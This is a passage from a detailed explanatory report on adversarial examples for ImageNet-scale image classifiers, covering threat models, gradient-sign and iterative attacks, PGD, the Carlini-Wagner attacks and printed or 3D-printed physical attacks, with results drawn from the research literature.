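# Adversarial attacks and defences for ImageNet-scale image classifiers

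## Image classifiers, ImageNet and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-known examples are photographs. An attacker adds a faint pattern of noise to a picture of a panda, and the classifier outputs "gibbon", although people still see a panda. Researchers first found such images for deep neural networks in 2013, and for the next few years they tested defences mostly on small datasets, such as tiny pictures of handwritten digits. From 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Florian Tramèr and colleagues, many of them at the research group Google Brain, extended both attacks and defences to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial machine learning in the era of large language models, calls robustness to small perturbations one of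 the field's "toy" problems and says it is still largely unsolved.

### What a classifier computes

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. A classifier uses these values to compute one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which this prediction is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true class is among the five most probable.

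The loss measures how wrong the model is on a given image. It is usually the cross-entropy, J(X, y) = −log p(y | X), where p(y | X) is the probability that the model assigns to the true class y of image X. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

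An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one number for each pixel value, which is how fast the loss would rise if that value alone increased slightly. If the number is positive, brightening the pixel in that colour raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening it does. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in training, gives all of these numbers at once. The gradient is exact only for infinitely small changes. How well it predicts the effect of a larger change depends on how close to linear the loss is near the image, and some defences have looked successful only because they made the loss less linear there.

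### ImageNet and its classifiers

The version of ImageNet used in this research has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which researchers use to measure accuracy. The classes include household objects, such as washing machines, and many obscure animals, such as the dhole, a wild dog.

Two families of neural network appear throughout this report. Inception models, from Google, use blocks that run filters of several sizes side by side and join the outputs. GoogLeNet was the first, and Inception v3 is the target in most of the early ImageNet experiments. ResNets (residual networks) have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, which makes it practical to train networks with 50, 101 or 152 layers. Inception ResNet v2 combines the two designs. The baseline in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) was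 an Inception v3 model with a clean accuracy of 78.4% top-1 and 94.0% top-5. Its top-1 error rate on unaltered images was therefore 21.6%, so an error rate of 30% under attack would be an increase of only about eight points.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a spammer could get a message past a linear spam filter by changing a few words while keeping it readable. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, extended such attacks to nonlinear classifiers. Their attack uses gradient descent to alter a malicious sample so that the classifier's score falls, while keeping the sample within a fixed distance of the original.

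They first tried this on a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier with a flat boundary between two classes, trained to tell 3s from 7s. The attack altered a 3 until the classifier output "7", though the picture only weakly resembled a 7. In the practical case, malware in PDF files, adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector. An attacker who had to train a substitute detector on just 100 samples did nearly as well.

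Neural networks looked much more robust in the same test, but this was because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, which left the attack without a useful gradient to follow. The attack made progress again when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the sample towards typical harmless files. Years later, researchers working on ImageNet repeated the error of mistaking a useless gradient for a robust model.

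Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples for deep networks. They used the optimisation method L-BFGS to search for the smallest change to a photograph that would produce a chosen wrong class. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches after changes that people could not see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some with a different architecture or different training data. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, treats this work and Biggio's as concurrent because Biggio's appeared earlier in 2013 but Goodfellow has an email about Szegedy's from 2012. Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while co-writing the Szegedy paper.

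In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that invisible changes can affect a deep network's output because the network behaves linearly, not because it is extremely nonlinear, as had been speculated earlier. A linear unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If every input value shifts by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Because this growth is proportional to n, negligible changes to enough inputs can change the sum substantially.

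They conjectured that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and it did. A single gradient computation produced the panda that GoogLeNet labels a gibbon, with a change of 0.007 per value, equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. This is good evidence that networks are linear enough to attack with little computation, but weaker evidence that linearity is the whole cause of adversarial examples. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites later work that proposes the entropy of the logits as an explanation instead.

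### The threat model

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want to achieve.

Most ImageNet work limits the largest change to any single pixel value. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, write this condition as ‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute entry of the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget. At ε = 16, each value may move up or down by as much as 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, chose 16 as their limit because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if at all. At ε = 128, their one-step perturbations made pictures unrecognisable to people.

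The main alternative is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it restricts the total change but lets the attacker concentrate that change anywhere in the image. In an image of 299 × 299 pixels, changing every colour value by 16 gives an L2 distance of about 8,300. Within the same limit, an attacker could instead turn about 350 pixels from black to white, enough to cover a patch of 18 × 18.

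Goodfellow prefers L∞ largely because it better separates changes that preserve an image's true class from changes that alter it. Invisibility has little to do with his reasoning. Scoring a classifier on an altered image requires the correct label, and asking people for it is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore reuse the original image's label and keep the change small enough for that label to stay true. L2 is a poor measure of whether a change is small enough. Among handwritten digits (excluding 1s, which often look like 7s), he found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2, while a digit with heavy random noise was 4.8 from its clean version. In L∞, the noise measures 0.3, less than the 0.76 between the closest two digits of different classes. On this view, ε, the maximum allowed change, should be as large as possible without changing the true class.

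A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and a black-box attacker does not. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who may probe the model, by submitting inputs and observing outputs, from those who may not and have to hope that images that fool their own model will also fool the target. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, the black-box attacker never probes the model but knows its architecture and training procedure and has the same training data. White-box attacks are the harsher test. They also require the defender to commit to a model before the attacker designs an attack. If the attacker had to move first, the defender could train on the attacks.

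An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts the class the attacker chose. Someone trying to enter a secure building by fooling a face recogniser needs a targeted attack, because the system must mistake them for a person who has access. Attacks also differ in how the image reaches the model. In a digital attack, such as uploading a doctored file to a website, the attacker sets the exact pixel values. In a physical attack, the model receives a camera image of an object or printout, so angle, distance and lighting interfere.

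Under any threat model, robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a defence that withstands the tested attacks may still fail against another. Kurakin and colleagues name this as a main reason why defences are so hard to evaluate.

### Why MNIST and CIFAR-10 did not settle the matter

Kurakin and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that before 2016, researchers had studied defences only on relatively small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST consists of 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. In one promising result on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on such examples.

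ImageNet classifiers are harder to defend than MNIST classifiers for several reasons, most obviously because the images are larger. An MNIST digit has 784 input values. An image at Inception v3's input size has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203, or 342 times as many, and in the linear argument the damage grows with the number of values. The real disadvantage is probably smaller, because weights tend to shrink as inputs get larger. ImageNet's classes are also much closer together than MNIST's ten digits. They include several breeds of sled dog, and an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one for another. Kurakin and colleagues found such mistakes uninteresting, so they designed an attack that aims at the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, such as an aeroplane for a dog.

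Adversarial training takes far more computation on ImageNet than on MNIST. Kurakin's adversarially trained Inception v3 took about 150,000 training steps on 50 machines with 32 images each, or 240 million image presentations. The adversarially trained MNIST networks of Tramèr and colleagues needed 12 passes through 60,000 much smaller images, or 720,000 presentations. Every adversarial example in training requires at least one extra gradient computation, and a multi-step attack requires one per step, so a defence that is practical on MNIST can require too much computation on ImageNet. Attacks also differed between the datasets. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) found that adversarial examples transferred from one ImageNet network to another less readily than earlier work on MNIST had suggested.

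The strongest argument against testing defences on MNIST is in an appendix by Tramèr and colleagues, which shows that classifiers barely need a defence on that dataset. The digits are nearly black and white. With pixels scaled to 0–1, over 80% of the values in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1 before classification, a perturbation of at most 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, can flip only the pixels in that middle band, and rounding removes all other changes. An ordinary network with this rounding step, and no adversarial training, had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box multi-step attack. That is similar to the robustness of the best-known adversarially trained MNIST model, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2017. A better attack might raise the error rate, but no attack within the budget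 can flip more than 6% of the pixels on average. Nobody knew of an equally simple trick for photographs. A good score on MNIST may therefore owe more to the nearly black-and-white images than to the defence.

### What the pixel budget leaves out

The same appendix shows that this success was narrow. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit by 20 degrees before running the multi-step attack, the accuracy of both the rounding model and Madry's fell to 65%, although rotation alone caused less than 5% error. Flipping five random pixels as well brought both below 50%. A person could still read these digits easily. The paper acknowledges that L∞ robustness is not an end goal for secure machine learning and uses it as a standard setting for comparing methods.

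Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that papers on defences had mostly studied games with no connection to any specific security concern. Goodfellow co-wrote the paper, so this is partly self-criticism. They list what a real attacker might be free to do. In the most restrictive case, the attacker can only make undetectable changes to an image that somebody else picked. In other cases, the attacker can make any change that preserves the content, submit any input that does not look suspicious, or submit any input at all.

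Their clearest example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past an automatic copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen. Viewers will notice the changes but won't mind, since they are on the pirate's side. The pirate therefore gains nothing by keeping each pixel within 16 steps of the original. An attacker may not need a perturbation at all. As Goodfellow points out, an attacker can look for a single input that the model already gets wrong and send it repeatedly.

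Goodfellow calls the small-budget problem a "toy game" and defends it as basic research because it is clearly defined and has proved very hard to win. Negative results on it also matter because a model that fails within the budget will fail against an attacker with more freedom, who can still use small perturbations. Success within the budget doesn't guarantee robustness to that stronger attacker. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would win the game and also hold up on inputs outside the budget. By 2018, the best results came from training directly against attacks within the budget, and the models that did well inside it were not robust outside it.

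## How perturbations are computed on ImageNet models

A white-box attacker with a fixed perturbation budget ε tries to maximise the model's loss J(X + δ, y) over all perturbations δ of the original image X with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. For Inception v3, δ has 268,203 entries and the loss is a complicated function of all of them, so finding the exact maximum is infeasible. The standard attacks differ mainly in how much computation they use to approximate it.

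### The fast gradient sign method

The cheapest approach replaces the loss with a linear approximation. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry gᵢ for each of the n pixel values. For a small perturbation,

J(X + δ, y) ≈ J(X, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can choose each one without regard to the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the budget allows, which means +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative. Together these choices give the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used to make the panda a gibbon:

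X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(X, y_true)).

FGSM finds the exact maximum of the linearised loss with one backpropagation pass. Its only error comes from treating the loss as linear. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, avoids this error, so FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s. With pixels scaled to 0–1 and a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

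FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. It changes a pixel value that barely affects the loss by as much as one that affects it strongly, because the max norm limits each change separately. An L2 limit applies to the combined size of all the changes, so the perturbation that most increases a linear approximation of the loss is proportional to the gradient itself.

Substituting FGSM's choice back into the approximation gives the predicted rise in the loss:

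ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient, and it shows how changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the loss. Suppose that moving one pixel value by one step changes the loss by 0.00001 on average. At ε = 1, FGSM moves all 268,203 values in the direction that raises the loss, for a predicted rise of about 2.7. A loss of 0.1 becomes 2.8, so the probability of the true class falls from 0.9 to about 0.06. Random noise of the same size barely changes the loss, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel. If all the gradient entries are equally large, the typical net effect is smaller by a factor of √n, here about 518, and the loss moves by roughly 0.005.

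*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard architectures this sum, the L1 norm of the gradient, grows as the square root of the number of inputs. By that rule, the norm is only about 18 times larger for an Inception v3 image than for an MNIST digit. The proof applies to networks before training, so it is only a rough guide to trained ones.

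### Aiming at the least likely class

FGSM pushes the model away from the true class without specifying where it should end up. With a thousand classes, that may be no further than a neighbouring breed of dog, which is why Kurakin and colleagues preferred to aim at the least likely class, y_LL. The one-step version is

X_adv = X − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(X, y_LL)).

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss computed with y_LL as the correct label. The method needs no true label, since the model's own output on the original image determines y_LL.

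A single step rarely makes the model predict the target class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images that Inception v3 classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest ε at which a one-step attack produced the target class. The attack succeeded for 2% of images when they picked the target at random, and for none when the target was the least likely class. One step towards the least likely class therefore usually makes the model predict some other wrong class. As an untargeted attack, it still works about as well as FGSM.

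### Many small steps

Single-step attacks perform poorly because the linear approximation they rely on breaks down well inside the usual budget. Tramèr and colleagues measured this on a standard Inception v3 with 1,000 random test images. The one-step least-likely-class attack reached, on average, only 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack with the same budget. The two attacks also produced very different perturbations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

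Goodfellow claimed that linearity explains adversarial examples. Networks built from rectified linear units, including Inception v3, are exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space, but their slope can change at every boundary between regions. If the linear explanation held strictly, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

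That conclusion seems too strong, because the number of boundaries does not measure how much the slope changes at each one. Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the target class's logit rises almost linearly from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. The gradient at the original image seems usable for choosing a direction but poor at predicting how far the loss will rise.

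The natural remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method, which other papers also call iterative FGSM. It starts from X₀ = X and repeats

X_{N+1} = Clip{X_N + α · sign(∇ₓJ(X_N, y_true))}.

Here α is the step size. After every step, the clipping rule brings each value back within the budget and within the range of a valid image. For an original value X and a proposed value X′, the rule is

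Clip{X′} = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so each step changes a pixel value by at most 1. They ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 20 steps at ε = 16 and 10 at ε = 8. They chose this number by rule of thumb so that a value could change by the full ε while the computation stayed manageable. At ε = 16, a value can move in the wrong direction on two steps and still change by the full ε.

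A budget of ε = 16 would allow a pixel value of 250 to become anything from 234 to 266, but the maximum pixel value of 255 narrows this to 234–255. In an attack with 20 steps of size 1, if the gradient for this value is positive at every step, the value reaches 255 after five steps. Each of the other 15 steps raises it to 256 and clipping returns it to 255, so the total change is only 5. If the gradient is always negative, the value reaches 234 after 16 steps and stays there for the last four. If the gradient is positive for eight steps and then negative for twelve, the value rises to 255, stays there for three steps, and then falls to 243, which is 7 below its starting point and well within the budget. FGSM cannot produce this result because it moves every value as far as the limits allow in the direction given by the first gradient.

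The iterative least-likely-class method makes the same change to the one-step method of the previous section:

X_{N+1} = Clip{X_N − α · sign(∇ₓJ(X_N, y_LL))}.

The target y_LL stays fixed throughout. With enough steps, the attack can reach a distant class. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, an iterative attack produced the least likely class for 98% of images, while the one-step attack produced it for none.

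### What the attacks did to Inception v3

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues ran these attacks on an undefended Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Its top-1 accuracy was about 78% without any attack. FGSM cut this by about half even at ε = 2, and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. The table gives top-1 accuracy under the other three attacks, from the same study.

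| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The one-step attack did slightly worse at ε = 16 than at ε = 8. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, also found that FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 fell at large budgets. They attribute this to FGSM's assumption that the loss is linear. A larger step moves the image further in a direction computed from the initial gradient, but the loss does not keep rising in that direction.

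The iterative least-likely-class method is much stronger. The model misclassified 99.3% of the images this method produced at ε = 16 and about 77% at ε = 2, so the often-quoted "over 99%" depends on the budget. At ε = 16, the method also usually pushed the true class out of the model's top five guesses. Top-5 accuracy was 4.4%, compared with 28.8% for the basic iterative method and 57.2% for the one-step attack.

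The basic iterative result is odd because, at ε = 16, the model still seems to have correctly classified about a third of the images it had originally got right, even after 20 steps of a white-box attack. Dong and colleagues ran essentially the same attack on Inception v3 with the same budget and ten steps, and fooled the model on all 1,000 of their images. Their choice of images can't explain the gap, because they used only images that the model classified correctly, which should make the attack harder. Carlini and Wagner also reached 100% success with their own version of the attack, and needed an average change of only about one unit on the 0–255 scale.

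One unusual model doesn't explain the 26% in the table either, since Kurakin and colleagues found error rates of only 73% to 79% on four separately trained models. The most likely cause is a detail of their implementation. Such problems are common. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and found that implementation issues kept many of them from finding better perturbations, or from running at all. The 26% is best read as a measurement of one implementation, and is weak evidence of how many images a good attacker would fail on.

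Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at or below 16 in their later experiments because they wanted perturbations to be hard to see and because a larger budget would have added little. The best attack leaves less than 1% accuracy at ε = 16, and FGSM gains nothing until ε passes 32. Above 32, FGSM's perturbations start to make images unrecognizable to people too, so an error by the model no longer means much.

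### Random starts and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made one change to the basic iterative method. Their attack starts from a random point within the budget, with each pixel value shifted by a random amount between −ε and ε, and then proceeds as before:

X_{N+1} = Π(X_N + α · sign(∇ₓJ(X_N, y_true))).

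The symbol Π denotes projection, which maps a point to the nearest allowed point. For the max norm, this is the same as clipping. The attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Kurakin and colleagues call the name confusing because it already referred to a general optimisation method and because the basic iterative method projects in the same way. The two attacks differ only in their starting points.

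The random start lets an attacker run the attack from many points and keep the most damaging result, which reduces the risk of getting stuck at a poor local maximum. It also keeps the attack from depending on the gradient at the original image, which can be misleading even when nearby gradients are informative. Tramèr and colleagues had used a random start in a one-step attack shortly before.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, so a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

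The experiment supports this only for small images and the networks they tried, and they conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. Like any other gradient attack, PGD can also fail if a model's gradients are uninformative throughout the perturbation budget, in which case a new starting point does not help.

Measured accuracy also depends on the attack's settings. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On the paper's robust MNIST model, using twenty random starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with the number of steps unchanged. Robust accuracy under PGD therefore means little without the number of steps and restarts. AutoAttack, today's standard test, includes versions of PGD that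 adjust the step size automatically.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The attacks so far take a budget and look for the most damaging image inside it. Optimisation-based attacks turn the problem round and look for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class. This was how Szegedy and colleagues first posed the problem in 2013: minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to the model assigning X + r to class l, with every pixel value staying in its valid range. The requirement on the class is hard to handle directly, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised

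c|r| + loss(X + r, l).

The constant c sets how much keeping the perturbation small matters relative to reaching the target class. They solved this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that can keep each value within fixed limits, and searched for the c that gave the smallest successful perturbation. On AlexNet the average change was about 0.0065 with pixels scaled to 0–1, or 1.7 steps out of 255. The attack is slow, and Kurakin and colleagues note that its perturbations are only just large enough to work, so rounding the pixels to whole numbers can undo them.

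Carlini and Wagner kept this basic plan and improved the parts. They found that cross-entropy works badly as the penalty, since its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows enormously on the way to the adversarial example. In their measurements it rose from about 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹, so no single value of c suits the whole search. (FGSM and its relatives avoid this problem because they use only the sign of the gradient.) Their penalty uses the logits Z instead:

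f(X′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z(X′)ᵢ − Z(X′)ₜ, −κ).

The inner term is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class t. It becomes negative once the model predicts t. With κ = 0, the penalty stops decreasing at that point, while a larger κ makes the attack continue until t outscores every other class by a wide margin.

The L2 version of the attack minimises ‖X′ − X‖₂² + c·f(X′). To keep pixels valid, it writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w with Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train networks. The reported tests tried 20 values of c, with up to 10,000 Adam iterations for each. The perturbations are so small that rounding to whole pixel values can spoil them, so the attack rounds the image and, where necessary, repairs it by adjusting one value at a time.

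The max norm needs a different treatment because its gradient involves only the largest change. Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by a tenth each time the attack gets all changes below it.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" reports attacks on Inception v3 that produced the chosen class for all 1,000 images. With pixels scaled to 0–1, the L2 attack needed an average distance of 0.96 for a random target class. Spread evenly over all 268,203 pixel values, that distance changes each value by less than half of an 8-bit step. The max-norm attack needed to change pixel values by at most about 1.5 steps for a random class and 2.6 for the least likely one. In extreme cases, changing only the lowest bit of each pixel was enough.

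The iterative gradient sign attack needed about 7.7 steps to reach the least likely class, three times as many as Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it ran about ten times faster. Both attacks are well within a budget of 16, so the extra computation helps very little against an undefended ImageNet model. It is more useful for measuring how close the nearest adversarial example is, or for attacking a defence that has made the ordinary loss gradient useless. Carlini and Wagner built their attacks for the second purpose. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, made the network's logits so large that gradients of the loss usually rounded to zero. Earlier attacks therefore failed on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, while Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image.

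## Perturbed images that are printed and photographed

Printing alters an image's colours, the room's light tints it, and a camera resamples it onto its own pixel grid. Since rounding alone can undo the smallest perturbations, printing and photographing an image might well undo most perturbations. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, by Kurakin and colleagues, tested this on Inception v3.

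### The 2016 experiment

For "Adversarial examples in the physical world", Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed clean and adversarial images side by side, several pairs to a sheet, on an office printer at 600 dots per inch. They then photographed each sheet by hand with a Nexus 5x phone. QR codes in the corners let a program find the sheet in the photo, correct the perspective and crop each image to a square of its original size. They discarded photos in which the program could not detect all four corners, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images. They worked in normal indoor light and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, without carefully controlling distance or angle. They did not adjust the attacks for the camera, so they treated their results as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could do.

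The experiment covered FGSM, the basic iterative method and the iterative least-likely-class method at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, with 102 images per condition. The "average case" used randomly chosen images to estimate how often an attacker succeeds on a picture that someone else chose. The "prefiltered case" used only images that the model classified correctly when clean but whose true class fell outside its top five predictions after the digital attack. The model also had to have a confidence of at least 0.8 in its prediction. This case represents an attacker who can choose the picture and check the attack on the model before printing anything.

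Accuracy on the photographs doesn't isolate the effect of the camera, since some attacks fail before printing and the model also makes mistakes on photographs of clean images. Kurakin and colleagues therefore defined the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after a transformation T:

d = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)] · C(T(X_adv)) / Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)].

C equals 1 if the model gives an image its true class and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over all the images. The denominator counts the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The numerator counts those that it classifies correctly again after the transformation, here printing and photographing. In the prefiltered case, every image meets both conditions in the denominator, so d is the model's accuracy on the adversarial photographs.

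### The strongest digital attack survived worst

The table gives top-1 results at ε = 16. The first three columns of figures are for the average case.

| Attack | Accuracy, digital | Accuracy, photographed | Destruction rate | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

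Printing and photographing the images barely weakened FGSM, which still lowered the model's accuracy by 43 points, from 79.8% on the matching clean photographs. The least-likely-class method lowered accuracy by only 11 points, from 71.1% on clean photographs. At ε = 4 that method had practically no effect in photographs, with 75.8% accuracy on adversarial ones and 76.8% on clean ones. FGSM was also weaker at small values of ε, and at ε = 2 its average-case destruction rate was 61.1%.

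With 102 images per condition, small differences mean little. Accuracy on the clean digital images ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% across the random samples. At ε = 16, the results of the three attacks are too far apart for this variation to explain their ranking.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute the ranking to the kind of perturbation each attack produces. FGSM changes pixel values by the full budget, which creates a crude pattern. The iterative attacks change many values by much less than the budget, and their patterns depend on a precise combination of values. Printing and photographing disturb that combination, which weakens the finely tuned patterns more than FGSM's.

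Prefiltering favoured the attacker for FGSM, as expected, but it raised the destruction rate for both iterative attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that the iterative attacks reach high confidence through subtle adjustments that a camera removes. The choice of images probably contributed too. The model correctly classified 95.8% of the clean photographs in the prefiltered least-likely-class group but only 81.8% in the FGSM group, so the FGSM filter seems to have kept images that the model classified less reliably even without an attack. That difference is much too small to explain the gap between destruction rates of 5.1% and 87.5%.

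To see which distortions stop an attack from working, "Adversarial examples in the physical world" applied several of them digitally to attacked versions of 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the examples from iterative attacks. The difference makes sense because changing brightness treats every pixel alike and leaves the pattern of the perturbation in place, while blur averages neighbouring pixels and JPEG discards fine detail.

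All these figures are for a white-box attacker. Kurakin and colleagues also showed printed pictures to the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source phone app that uses a different model from the one they had attacked. The app labelled a clean print of a washing machine "washer" and mislabelled the adversarial prints. This shows that a printed example can transfer to another model, but they tried only a few pictures, too few to give a success rate, and ran no detailed experiments on transfer through a camera.

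### Optimising over many viewpoints

In the 2016 experiment, the phone faced the page and software then straightened the picture, but a robot or a car sees objects from varying positions. Luo and colleagues in 2016 and Lu and colleagues in 2017 reported that standard adversarial examples often stop working after minor transformations, and Lu's group saw no need to worry about them in self-driving cars.

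Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, accepted that standard attacks have this weakness and built the transformations into the attack. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), starts from a probability distribution T over the changes an image may undergo on its way to the classifier. One draw t from T might be a rotation by ten degrees in slightly dimmer light. The attacker then looks for the altered image X′ that minimises the expected loss for a target class y_t:

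minimise E_{t∼T}[J(t(X′), y_t)] subject to E_{t∼T}[d(t(X′), t(X))] < ε.

E denotes the average over T, and d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation. Here ε limits that average difference, so it isn't the per-pixel budget used elsewhere. In practice Athalye and colleagues replaced the limit with a penalty and minimised

E_{t∼T}[J(t(X′), y_t) + λ‖LAB(t(X′)) − LAB(t(X))‖₂].

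LAB is a colour space in which distances between colours roughly match the differences people see, and λ sets how much weight visible changes get. At each step, the attack samples random transformations, averages the gradient over them and updates the image by projected gradient descent.

The same method works on solid objects. X is the object's texture, the colour pattern on its surface, and t renders the object in some pose. For a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to the texture is easy to compute. For real 3D printing, Athalye and colleagues also varied the lighting, the camera noise and the printer's colour errors, with each colour channel scaled by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3.

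"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes. On 1,000 flat ImageNet images, the model predicted the target class for an average of 96.4% of simulated views, which included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. On 200 simulated objects (ten 3D models with twenty targets each), the average was 83.4%, with wide variation between objects. The paper also tested two 3D-printed objects, a turtle and a baseball, using 100 photographs of each taken from different positions around it. The model labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16% and was correct in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and was correct in 10%. It classified unperturbed prints of both objects correctly every time.

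The two printed objects contradict the claim that adversarial examples work only when viewed face-on, at least for an attacker who knows the model's parameters, but they are too few to estimate a general success rate. Athalye and colleagues also found that a broader distribution of transformations, such as a wider range of views, generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of their perturbations were noticeable.

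### Putting the printer and camera inside the attack

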